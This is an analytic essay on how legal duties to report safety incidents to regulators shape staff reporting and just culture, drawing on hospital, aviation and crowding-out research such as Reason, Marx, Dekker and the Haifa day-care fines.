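# How Legal Duties to Report Safety Incidents to Regulators Affect Internal Reporting and Just Culture

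## What is reported, to whom, and who decides?

An external reporting duty legally requires an organisation to tell an outside body, usually a regulator, when something in its work has gone dangerously wrong. Hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices all have one, and in September 2025 California enacted one for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Lawmakers impose these duties to get early warning of dangers that recur across an industry and to help hold organisations responsible for harm.

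Organisations mostly learn of their own failures from staff. An internal report is a worker's account of an error, hazard or failure, given to the worker's own organisation. Virtually all US hospitals have a system for collecting such reports, according to *Incident Reporting* (Nuckols, 2011). Risk managers first built these systems to spot injuries that might lead to lawsuits, which may help explain why staff remain wary of them. A legal duty to report to a regulator can push managers to listen more closely to staff, but it can also teach staff that anything they write down may reach an inspector. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on who makes the decisions that determine whether an error is reported to the regulator.

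### From a drug error to a regulator in six steps

After a patient's heart surgery, a bag of lidocaine, a drug that steadies the heartbeat, was hung in place of a bag of heparin, which prevents blood clots. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, opened a 1996 paper with this case, and Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises it. At least six health professionals were responsible for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. At this first step nobody decides whether to report, because the person who makes such an error seldom knows it, and the patient bears the risk.

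The second step is for someone to notice the error. Here, an evening nurse noticed it while checking a patient who had arrived more than 24 hours earlier. Most errors go unnoticed. For *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues audited 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of them, about a quarter.

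After changing the bag, the nurse can carry on with her shift or file an internal report. Filing takes time and may expose a colleague. Nuckols lists other deterrents: hospital staff fear that a report will surface in a performance review or a lawsuit, are unsure what counts as reportable, and doubt that the hospital will do anything with it. Some nurses call the system a "black hole". The nurse's choice also depends heavily on whether the hospital has a just culture, an agreed practice of not punishing honest error. In the most authoritarian unit that Edmondson studied, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

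People report few of the incidents that occur, a gap known as underreporting. In the Australian audit, the incident system held reports on 25 of the 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Observers also watched staff make 2,883 clinical errors in giving drugs, 144 of which harmed a child, and none had an incident report. Underreporting is uneven across professions. According to Nuckols, nurses write 50% to 80% of hospital incident reports and physicians 1% to 3%, so the reports largely reflect nursing, although physicians' care played a part in 94% of the adverse events in one landmark study.

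Once a report exists, a manager classifies it, deciding whether the incident was an error or a known complication and whether the harm was serious. This determines whether the report is escalated, meaning passed up to people with more authority or out to a regulator. Managers can misclassify incidents in good faith. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), describes a hospital that did not escalate a case of bowel infection because staff believed the patient had it on arrival. The inspector general's physician reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Managers also have an incentive to play down incidents, because each serious classification adds to the count by which their superiors judge them. At the radar facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth airport,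 managers deliberately relabelled air traffic controllers' errors to keep that count down. The US transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that they had reclassified 39 errors as pilots' mistakes and 23 as "non-events".

Fifth, the organisation reports to the outside body. A risk manager or compliance officer typically makes the decision, often with a lawyer's advice. California gives a hospital five days from detecting a listed adverse event to report it, or 24 hours if the danger is urgent and continuing, according to LegalFix's *CA Health & Safety Code § 1279.1* (2019). Health Information & the Law's *Health & Safety Code §1279.1* notes that the list includes medication errors that kill or seriously disable a patient. If the patient with the lidocaine came to no lasting harm, the hospital would not have to report the error to the state. The fine for not reporting a listed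 event is at most $100 a day, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1280.4*. A hospital that withheld a report for a year would owe at most about $36,500, which is small compared with the possible consequences of reporting honestly.

A report can lead to the sixth step, the regulator's response. The California Department of Public Health must send inspectors or open an investigation within 48 hours or two business days when it learns of imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the California Board of Registered Nursing explained when the law was new. The department also posts details of substantiated events on its website for consumers, according to its notice to hospitals, *AFL 07-10*. Officials decide how hard to pursue a case, and they too have reputations to protect. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose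 AI*, point out that regulators sometimes have a reason not to seek out reports, if a large number would make them look bad.

### Why the regulator depends on the nurse

A regulator can hear about some errors from patients' complaints, relatives' lawsuits or journalists. But most drug errors leave nothing an outsider could recognise, so what the regulator knows about those starts with what staff told the hospital. The US health department's inspector general traced 35 harm events that state rules required hospitals to report. Hospitals had reported three and had no internal record of 31 of the other 32 (HHS OIG, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting*, 2012).

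A duty to report can therefore reduce the number of reports the regulator receives. In an invented example, 1,000 reportable errors happen in a hospital in a year, staff notice 500, and they file internal reports on 40% of those, or 200. If the hospital forwards half, the regulator receives 100.

Now the legislature adds heavy penalties for failing to forward. The hospital's lawyers worry about the penalties, and the forwarding rate rises from 50% to 90%. Each report now leads to an inspection, so staff are afraid to report and do so for only 20% of the incidents they notice. The hospital receives 100 internal reports and forwards 90 to the regulator. The hospital learns of half as many incidents as before and the regulator learns of slightly fewer, even though compliance at the fifth step has nearly doubled.

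The number of errors that reach the regulator is the number that happen, multiplied by the share that staff notice, the share of those that they report, and the share of those reports that the organisation classifies as reportable and sends on. A duty acts directly only on the last share, but the regulator learns more only if the product of all three rises. In the example, staff reporting halved, so the share forwarded would have had to double for the regulator to receive as many reports as before, and it grew only 1.8 times. The hospital loses more than the regulator, because it gains nothing from forwarding reports and bears the full loss of internal ones. This arithmetic does not show that a duty actually makes staff afraid to report. They might report more if managers who now face penalties start asking for reports and thanking people for them.

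### Four differences between duties

External duties vary widely and are likely to have different effects. Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by seven features: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far a danger has turned into harm, whether the law compels reporting, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. Four contrasts from that list matter most to a worker deciding whether to speak up.

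A duty to report can fall on the organisation or on the individual. California places it on the hospital, which holds the licence and pays the fine, so the nurse with the lidocaine bag has no legal duty to report to the state. Danish law places it on health workers themselves. Under a personal duty, a worker who stays silent breaks the law. That is a threat, but it also lets her tell an angry colleague that she had to report.

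Reports can be confidential or public, and confidentiality can cover the worker's identity, the organisation's, or both. A hospital may keep a nurse's name confidential and still be named on a government website. Any pressure on the nurse then comes from managers who would have preferred to keep the event inside the hospital.

The third contrast is whether the report can lead to punishment. Wei and Heim argue that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals call for opposite designs, and that people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. American aviation's best-known voluntary scheme separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. American hospitals' reporting duties seem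 to mix the two goals fairly often. Of the 26 state systems that the health department's inspector general examined for 2008, 23 routinely investigated reported events and 18 used the reports to send safety information back to hospitals, so at least 15 must have done both.

Lastly, a duty may cover only serious harm or extend to near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Most American states limited theirs to a subset of events, usually those that ended in death or permanent disability, while Pennsylvania required hospitals to report every event regardless of severity. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a duty limited to serious harm would formally apply to very few internal reports. But a nurse does not classify her own report, and when she files it she may not know how the patient will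 fare or whether a manager will decide that the duty applies. Staff could therefore become cautious about filing many reports that the duty does not cover.

### The trouble with counting reports

A rise in internal reports after a duty takes effect can mean that more incidents occurred or that people became more willing to report them. Comparing counts from before and after the duty therefore cannot show by itself whether the duty changed behaviour.

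Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors, but across eight units in two teaching hospitals she found the reverse. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The correlation was 0.79 for errors known only because staff volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in patients' charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking largely matched the detected error rates. The sample was very small, and Edmondson stressed that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected. Still, her interpretation that people in well-led units were more willing to report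 errors fits the pattern better than the idea that good managers cause mistakes.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a real decline in safety to more candid reporting. Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, attributed most of the rise to better reporting, including a new non-punitive programme in which controllers report their own errors. DOT OIG's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested that explanation against the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where software had detected errors automatically for years. Errors there also rose, by 39%, from 353 to 489. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in southern California that had counted as normal until the FAA's safety oversight office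 withdrew a waiver. Together these account for 283 of the 653 additional errors, or 43%. More candid reporting may explain part of the remainder, but better replay tools and stricter checks on radio phrasing also contributed, and the share due to each is unknown.

The auditors had a measure that did not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. The nearest equivalent in hospitals is chart review, in which trained reviewers search patients' records for errors and harm. Their count provides the total needed to calculate a reporting rate. If reviewers find 200 errors and staff reported 20, the rate is 10%, and a later rise to 20% is good evidence of greater candour even if the number of errors has changed. Chart review still misses some errors, since a nurse who gives the wrong dose without realising it will record the right one. To catch such errors, the Australian researchers had to watch staff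 give 5,137 doses.

Surveys can show whether people are afraid and of what, which charts cannot, but the results depend on who replies. Edmondson's survey went to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, of whom 159 answered, and frightened staff may well be the least likely to respond. A before-and-after comparison is the most direct test of a law, provided that researchers also have either similar workplaces the law did not cover or an independent measure of how many errors occurred. Without either, they cannot tell whether a hospital whose reports doubled in the year after a new duty became more honest, became more dangerous or changed its definition of an error.

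## What does a just culture ask of an organisation?

Before a nurse reports an error, she wants to know what will happen to her if she does. Just-culture theory concerns how an employer can tell her this credibly in advance. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in "Engineering a Safety Culture", a chapter of his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*.

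A just culture requires an organisation to separate the few unsafe acts that deserve punishment from the many that don't, using principles that staff know beforehand and accept, and then to stick to those principles. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty because a few unsafe acts involve sabotage, drug abuse or recklessness, and the workforce would not find an amnesty that covered them credible. Colleagues usually know who habitually breaks the rules, and watching them get away with it damages morale. But Reason also thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame, so an employer that routinely punishes errors mostly punishes the wrong people.

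### Reason's decision tree

Reason offered a decision tree for this. An investigator applies it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a serious close call, asking these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the act is highly culpable, though less so if the person was treating an illness.
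3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. Breaking a bad one is a "system-induced violation".
4. Would someone else with similar qualifications and experience probably have done the same in those circumstances? If so, the error is blameless, although a person with a history of such errors may need training or a different job.
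5. If not, did the person lack proper training or experience, or did the employer choose the wrong person for the job? If so, the fault lies largely with the system. If not, the error may be negligent.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. It guards against hindsight, because the investigator has to consider events as they looked to the people involved at the time. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

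The fifth question protects people who fail the test through no fault of their own. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained colleague would not have wired the signals that way, but the technician had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision, so Reason attributed the error to the system. Reason also left a grey area in the tree, between drug use with a medical excuse and possible negligence, that includes most knowing violations.

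### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later trained as a lawyer, adapted these ideas for American hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). He began with four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had replaced them with the three categories many hospitals now use. In *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, Kumah (2025) pairs each category with a response.

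| Behaviour | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An inadvertent slip or lapse | Redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A shortcut that adds risk, which the person does not notice or believes is justified | Coach the person |
| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Consider discipline |

At-risk behaviour, the middle category, matters most for reporting. Marx said that nurse managers regard it as the biggest contributor to harm, and he cited a US airline that found knowing violations of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps. An employer that disciplined every knowing violation would soon stop hearing about them, because staff would say they had followed the procedure.

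Marx also wanted employers to ignore how badly things turned out when they disciplined staff. Parkland Hospital in Dallas once gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. The outcome added 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if it killed the patient. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse whose patient was lucky might score 10 to 20, while a careful nurse whose patient died would score in the 80s or 90s. The careful nurse could not have avoided the penalty by choosing differently, so it could only deter her from reporting the error.

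### One mislabelled tube

A case that Marx devised shows how the two schemes work. Early in the morning, a new phlebotomist draws blood from a patient, Ms Jones. Hospital procedure requires her to label the tubes at the bedside. But the bright lights annoy Ms Jones, so the phlebotomist turns them off and takes the tubes to the nurses' station to label there. A nurse puts down an unlabelled tube of someone else's blood nearby. The phlebotomist mistakes it for one of her own that has rolled away, and labels it with Ms Jones's details. The hospital uses that tube to determine Ms Jones's blood type, and she has a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion that follows.

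On Reason's tree, the phlebotomist committed two unsafe acts. She left the bedside deliberately but meant no harm, and she knew she was breaking a procedure. The verdict therefore depends on whether the procedure was workable. This was possibly a reckless violation if she could easily have kept the lights on for another minute, but a system-induced one if the ward's routine made bedside labelling impractical.

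The mislabelling was a slip, and on its own it would probably pass the substitution test, since anyone might confuse two unlabelled tubes. But Reason treated a slip as more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a procedure, because they should have realised that breaking it made mistakes more likely. So the investigator has to ask again whether the procedure was workable.

Marx judged in 2001 that the phlebotomist had been negligent and had knowingly broken a rule, but had not been reckless, because she saw no significant risk in labelling the tubes at the nurses' station. Under his later categories, leaving the bedside looks like at-risk behaviour, for which her supervisor should coach her. The mislabelling is a human error, and the hospital might respond by installing a bedside label printer. She would not face discipline even if Ms Jones had died.

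The two schemes can reach different conclusions, because Reason's depends heavily on the quality of the procedure, while Marx's depends heavily on what the phlebotomist believed about the risk. An investigator can hardly find out what she believed without asking her. Marx wondered whether she would have given the same account if she had expected punishment for a deliberate violation. She might have said that she had labelled everything at the bedside and could not explain the mix-up, and the hospital would have had no reason to buy the printer.

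### Who draws the line?

Somebody decides afterwards whether a procedure was "workable" or a risk "unjustifiable". Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University's aviation school, centred his criticism on this. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argued that people attach culpability to an act later rather than uncover it in the act, however careful the investigation, and that what matters is who has the power to attach it.

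One of Dekker's examples is a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died during or soon after his operations. Dekker pointed out that one could also describe the deaths as a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or as the fault of a hospital that gave the surgeon only medical students to assist him. Each description calls for a different remedy from different people. Whoever chooses the description may also have something to hide. For instance, a regulator can draw attention away from its own poor supervision by pursuing an individual.

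Reason and Marx had conceded much of this objection, so it does not defeat their positions. Reason suggested that a "jury" of the worker's peers should decide whether a procedure was workable. Marx said in 2007 that a hospital cannot simply proclaim what is reckless, because local custom largely decides it. Everyone would call it reckless for a surgeon to operate without scrubbing, yet hospitals tolerated doctors who cleaned their hands only about half the time on their rounds. Marx also found that hospital staff held nurses and doctors to very different standards for the same lapse in hand hygiene, which supports Dekker's point about power.

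Dekker accepted that someone has to judge. He advised organisations to decide who that will be before anything goes wrong, to have a safety department handle incidents instead of the worker's manager, and to involve the worker's peers in any decision about her standing. A hospital could follow this advice and also use Reason's decision tree.

### The restorative alternative

In the third edition of his book *Just Culture*, Dekker went further and set out an approach based on restorative justice. It replaces the question of which rule someone broke with three others: who was hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need? In the phlebotomist's case, Ms Jones needs treatment, an honest explanation and perhaps an apology. The phlebotomist may be badly shaken and need support. The hospital has obligations to both of them, and to future patients, whose tubes could get mixed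 up in the same way.

Many people think that a just culture lets wrongdoers off. After the ValuJet crash of 1996 killed 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week* wrote that people who fail to do their jobs correctly need some fear of prosecution. The official commentary on the American Model Penal Code, which Marx quotes, argues more carefully that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to think before they act, even where the harm would be inadvertent. A family whose child has died may also want someone to answer for it, whether or not punishment would prevent another death.

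Dekker replied that holding people accountable is different from blaming them. Someone who expects blame gives a less detailed account of what happened, and the threat of punishment discourages people from reporting errors without preventing the errors. This argument is convincing for slips, which nobody chooses to make, but less so for deliberate risks, which people can be deterred from taking. Dekker also acknowledged that rules protecting people who report errors can harm victims by keeping information from patients and families who are entitled to it.

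The best-known test of the restorative approach took place at Mersey Care, a community and mental health trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff. Half of its clinical staff had said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events. Over about 18 months, the trust replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected, and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. Someone still had to judge what counted as a threat, and therefore which staff could be suspended.

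*Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the results. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. Reports of adverse events rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. The evaluators also estimated an economic benefit of about £2.5 million. They assumed that half of the savings they found came from the programme, but gave no detailed basis for this. The trust separately reported a 54% fall in disciplinary investigations over two years, while its workforce more than doubled (NHS England, 2019).

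The fall in disciplinary cases is good evidence that the trust kept its promise, since managers decide how many cases to open, but it reveals little about whether staff became more candid. The rise in reports is more direct evidence of candour, but the evaluators had to assume that the number of incidents stayed roughly constant, and they began measuring before the programme started. They had no comparison trust and did not interview front-line staff. Two of the five authors worked for Mersey Care and a third was Dekker.

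Evaluations of other programmes do not fill the gap. Turner, Dekker and colleagues (2022) reported that a restorative programme improved the inclusion of those affected, the experience of staff involved in incidents and the quality of recommendations. These are worthwhile outcomes, but none of them measures how often staff report incidents. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (2026), a systematic review of 44 studies, found none that followed staff over time to see whether an organisation's response to an incident changed how often they reported. Fair treatment plausibly leads to more reports, but hospitals have adopted the idea on much weaker evidence than its popularity suggests.

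### Why the same policy works in one unit and fails in another

A written policy also works only if nurses' own managers follow it. Edmondson found more detected errors in better-led hospital units, and the units differed sharply in what staff expected to happen if they spoke up. One nurse described being put on trial, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said that the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

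Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief among members of a team that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. It is different from being close-knit, since members of a close-knit team may be reluctant to challenge one another, and it does not imply lax standards. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that psychologically safe teams showed more learning behaviour, including talking about errors. Once she accounted for psychological safety, confidence in the team's ability made no separate difference to this behaviour.

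Later research on nurses had similar findings. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator*, surveyed 526 nurses in South Korea. Those with more inclusive managers were more willing to speak up and report errors, partly because they felt psychologically safer. But the survey was done at a single point in time and asked about intentions, which nurses may not act on. It is less clear whether patients end up safer. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025), a systematic review, found a significant relationship between the two in only five of nine studies.

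Psychological safety and a just culture protect staff against different things. Even if a hospital guarantees that no nurse will lose her job over an honest error, a nurse may not report one because her manager would humiliate her in front of colleagues. A kind manager, however, cannot stop the human resources department from disciplining her. An external reporting duty is therefore likely to affect staff unevenly even within one hospital, because some managers will pass the pressure on to their staff and others will shield them from it.

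### What an employer cannot promise

An employer can make reliable promises only about decisions it controls. A hospital decides whether to suspend a nurse and which department reads her report, but a licensing board decides whether to open a case against her, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. Marx gave the example of Washington State, whose legislature had listed negligence that injures a patient as unprofessional conduct, alongside fraud and the illegal distribution of drugs. A hospital there could promise to coach a nurse after an error, but it could not stop the state from disciplining her for it.

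Reason found that successful aviation reporting schemes made reporting easy and gave reporters quick, useful feedback. They also built trust by protecting reporters from discipline as far as practicable, maintaining confidentiality, and separating those who collect reports from those who can punish. A duty to report to a regulator can undermine all three of these protections at once if the regulator learns who was involved and can impose penalties. Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, who helped run such schemes, warned that disciplining even one reporter could stop the flow of useful reports.

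The theory therefore predicts that an external duty will discourage internal reports to the extent that staff expect those reports to reach someone who has not promised them any protection. A duty need not have this effect, because a regulator can also make promises. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority required airlines to report safety events, but promised not to start legal proceedings over inadvertent breaches that it learned of only through those reports, except in cases of gross negligence. It also told airlines it expected them not to punish staff for such lapses. British Airways had a similar policy, and its crews filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990. The scheme was new in 1990, so reporting would probably have grown anyway, but the duty to report to the regulator evidently did not prevent that growth.

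A regulator, like an employer, cannot guarantee that someone who reports an incident won't be prosecuted, because prosecutors and courts make their own decisions. A 2003 European Union directive required member states not to prosecute people for what they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but Dekker pointed out that each state's courts would decide what that meant. A nurse or pilot deciding whether to report therefore has to guess how prosecutors and courts will judge what she did. Dekker expected uncertainty about who decides what is unacceptable to outweigh any guidance on what counts as unacceptable.

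## Why might a legal duty make people less willing to speak up, or more?

Just-culture theory predicts that staff will report less to their employer if their reports may reach an outsider who has not promised to protect them from punishment. But a legal duty to report to a regulator could also affect internal reporting in other ways, some of which should increase it.

| Mechanism | Prediction for employees | Prediction for managers |
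|---|---|---|
| Crowding out: a command weakens the person's own motive | Report what the law lists, and less of everything else | Stop asking for more than the legal minimum |
| Fear of outside punishment | Report fewer errors, above all their own, or describe them vaguely | Classify incidents as less serious |
| Paperwork | Leave out minor incidents and near misses | Move safety staff from minor reports to legally required ones |
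| A stated norm | See reporting as part of the job | Find it harder to treat a reporter as disloyal |
| Cover for the reporter | Report colleagues' errors more readily, because "I had no choice" | Escalate more readily, with the same excuse |
| A reason to detect incidents | Find that reporting is easier and that managers ask for it | Pay for reporting systems and chart reviews |

Employees and managers can therefore respond to the same law in opposite ways, as in the hypothetical hospital where staff filed fewer reports but managers forwarded more of them.

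The paperwork that a legal duty creates can discourage reporting even where nobody is afraid. Suppose a hospital's safety officer has 40 hours a month and spends half an hour on each minor report, so she can handle 80. If two incidents a month now fall under the duty, and each takes her 12 hours to investigate and document, she has time for only 32 minor reports. The staff who filed the other 48 then have good reason to doubt that the hospital will act, and Nuckols found that such doubts already deter staff from reporting.

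Only some laws let a nurse tell her colleagues that she had no choice but to report an incident. A nurse in Denmark can say this, but in California only the risk manager, who reports for the hospital, can. A Californian nurse could say it too if the hospital's own rules required nurses to report. The excuse also does little for someone reporting her own mistake, since she has no colleague to appease.

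Managers have a reason to look for incidents only if failing to find them carries some risk. If a duty begins when the organisation learns of an incident, managers may be better off not knowing about it.

### How an outside command can weaken a motive

Crowding out is the least obvious of these mechanisms. One of its two origins is *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which Richard Titmuss argued that paying people for their blood would undermine the values that lead them to give it, and so reduce donations. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, point out that Titmuss had no serious empirical evidence. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, who reviewed Titmuss's book, saw no reason why a higher price should not bring in more blood.

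Starting in 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci ran laboratory experiments in which people who were rewarded for an interesting task lost some of their interest in it. Self-determination theory, which he developed with Richard Ryan, attributes this to people's need to feel that their actions are their own. A nurse may report near misses because she cares about patients. If a law then requires her to report, she may come to see reporting as an obligation and lose interest in reporting anything the law doesn't cover. She may also feel that the legislature has given her no credit for already reporting voluntarily.

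Frey and Jegen argue that an outside intervention weakens people's own motives when they experience it as controlling and strengthens them when they experience it as supportive. They give the example of a patient who kept neglecting to take her blood-pressure pills, despite her doctor's warnings and several trips to the emergency room. She began taking them after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

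Frey and Jegen also express the theory as a simple model, which can be adapted to reporting. A person reports incidents up to the point where one more report would cost her as much as it is worth to her. Let *m* be the change in the value she places on one more report when an outside body intervenes, and *c* the change in what that report costs her. The amount she reports then changes by

(*m* − *c*) / *k*

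where *k* is a positive number that reflects how quickly extra reports become more costly and less worthwhile. Standard economics assumes that *m* is zero, because people's own motives stay fixed, and that *c* is negative, because a penalty for silence makes reporting the cheaper option. Reporting must then rise. Crowding out makes *m* negative, and if the loss of motive is larger than the fall in cost, reporting declines.

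In the model, however, the person who faces the penalty is also the one who has to act. A law that penalises the hospital for silence gives managers more reason to report, but it may make reporting riskier for the nurse, because an inspector can now read her report. She would then report less even if her own motive were as strong as before. A fall in internal reports after a new duty is therefore not by itself evidence of crowding out.

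### Fines for late parents

The best-known field experiment on the subject took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six of the ten centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late.

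Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. They averaged 16 over the 12 weeks with the fine. The centres then cancelled the fine without explanation, and in the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

Frey and Jegen count this as crowding out: parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and the fine replaced it with a commercial relationship. Gneezy and Rustichini were less sure. They thought parents might have come to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy, but to explain why lateness persisted after the fine ended, they had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." Their other explanation was that the fine taught parents how lenient the centre was, which does not depend on moral feelings. The contract had not mentioned lateness,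 so parents could fear a drastic response, such as the child's expulsion. The fine showed them that the centre was lenient, and they remembered this after the fine ended. The data could not show which explanation was right.

If the fine changed parents' behaviour by giving them information, organisations may likewise learn from a low penalty how little they risk by staying silent. California's maximum of $100 a day for an unreported event could have this effect on a hospital's lawyers without changing any nurse's motives. Under either explanation, repealing a badly designed penalty might not restore the earlier behaviour.

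Fines do not always backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. When a French city later fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had included parents in the working group that prepared the fine, and had justified it by the burden on staff instead of the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Crowding theory recommends consultation and explanation because they should make a penalty feel less controlling. But the threat of exclusion also kept parents afraid of a harsher penalty, a fear the Haifa parents may have lost, so the French case doesn't settle which explanation is right either.

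### Payment for accepting nuclear waste

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar reversal with rewards. In the spring of 1993 they asked 305 people in a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When they asked again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year, acceptance fell to 24.6%. The amount made no significant difference, and even the lowest was nearly half of a typical respondent's monthly household income. In a separate survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

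American results are weaker. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans in which an offer of annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition, which is less striking than driving away half the supporters. Willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious people thought the risk was to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. In all these surveys, people were only saying what they would do.

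Psychologists have disputed how general crowding out is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed experiments on the effect and concluded that it was largely a myth. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner replied in 1999. They analyzed 68 experiments and found that tangible rewards reliably reduced people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed. They objected that the earlier review had left out nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers and had included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose. Frey and Jegen side with Deci, but Frey had helped develop crowding theory and had co-written several of the studies in their survey.

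Hardly anyone enjoys filling in an incident report, so the motive that a law might crowd out is concern for patients or colleagues. The Swiss survey is closer to that kind of motive than Deci's experiments are. A badly designed duty could reduce reporting most among people who already report a lot voluntarily. Nurses write most hospital incident reports and physicians very few, so crowding out should affect nurses more, and a duty might still raise reporting among physicians.

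### What people infer from a law

Scholars of the expressive function of law argue that a law can change behaviour independently of any penalty, because people take it as evidence of what others approve of. This matters most when people misjudge what others approve of. Every physician in a department might privately think that colleagues should report errors, yet say nothing because each assumes the others would think reporting disloyal. A statute that requires reporting gives them all a reason to revise that assumption at the same time.

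Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, has argued that no version of expressive theory gives the meaning of a law real moral weight. His objection is philosophical, and a law's message could still influence behaviour even if he is right. Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler found in laboratory games that pointing to one outcome made players more likely to coordinate on it, even when they knew it had been picked at random. But players in such games want to coordinate, whereas a physician who expects a lawsuit may keep quiet even while fully agreeing that reporting is right.

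### Rewards, fines, duties and protections compared

Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested these ideas against one another in an experiment on reporting illegality, published in the Texas Law Review as *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They surveyed 2,081 working adults in the United States, who all read the same story. An employee of a construction company, staying late at the office, finds a document showing that the company has used inferior parts and skipped required tests on a government highway contract. The government is overpaying by about $10 million.

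The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of eight descriptions of the law:

- a reward of $1,000,000 for reporting
- a reward of $1,000
- a duty to report, with the $1,000,000 reward
- a duty, with the $1,000 reward
- protection from retaliation for one year
- a duty, with that protection
- a duty, with a $10,000 fine
- a duty alone.

People rated how likely they, their colleagues and most other people would be to report the company. Their ratings of their own behaviour were highest for the duty with the large reward and lowest for the small reward of $1,000 on its own, which scored below a duty or protection alone. Crowding-out theory would predict this if $1,000 is enough to make reporting feel like a transaction but too little to be worth the trouble. The duty still influenced people's predictions about themselves when it came with no fine or protection.

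The more the company's conduct outraged respondents, the more likely they were to say they would report it. Feldman and Lobel concluded that when people find a violation morally offensive, a duty may be enough, and a reward may be unnecessary or even reduce reporting. When people feel no moral need to report, the law has to provide more of the motive, and a small reward was the worst way to provide it. However, respondents rated the conduct after reading about the law, so the law may have influenced how wrong they judged it to be.

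No group in the experiment read the story without a law, so the results can compare a duty with a reward but can't show that a duty makes people more willing to report than they would be without one. The type of law also explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

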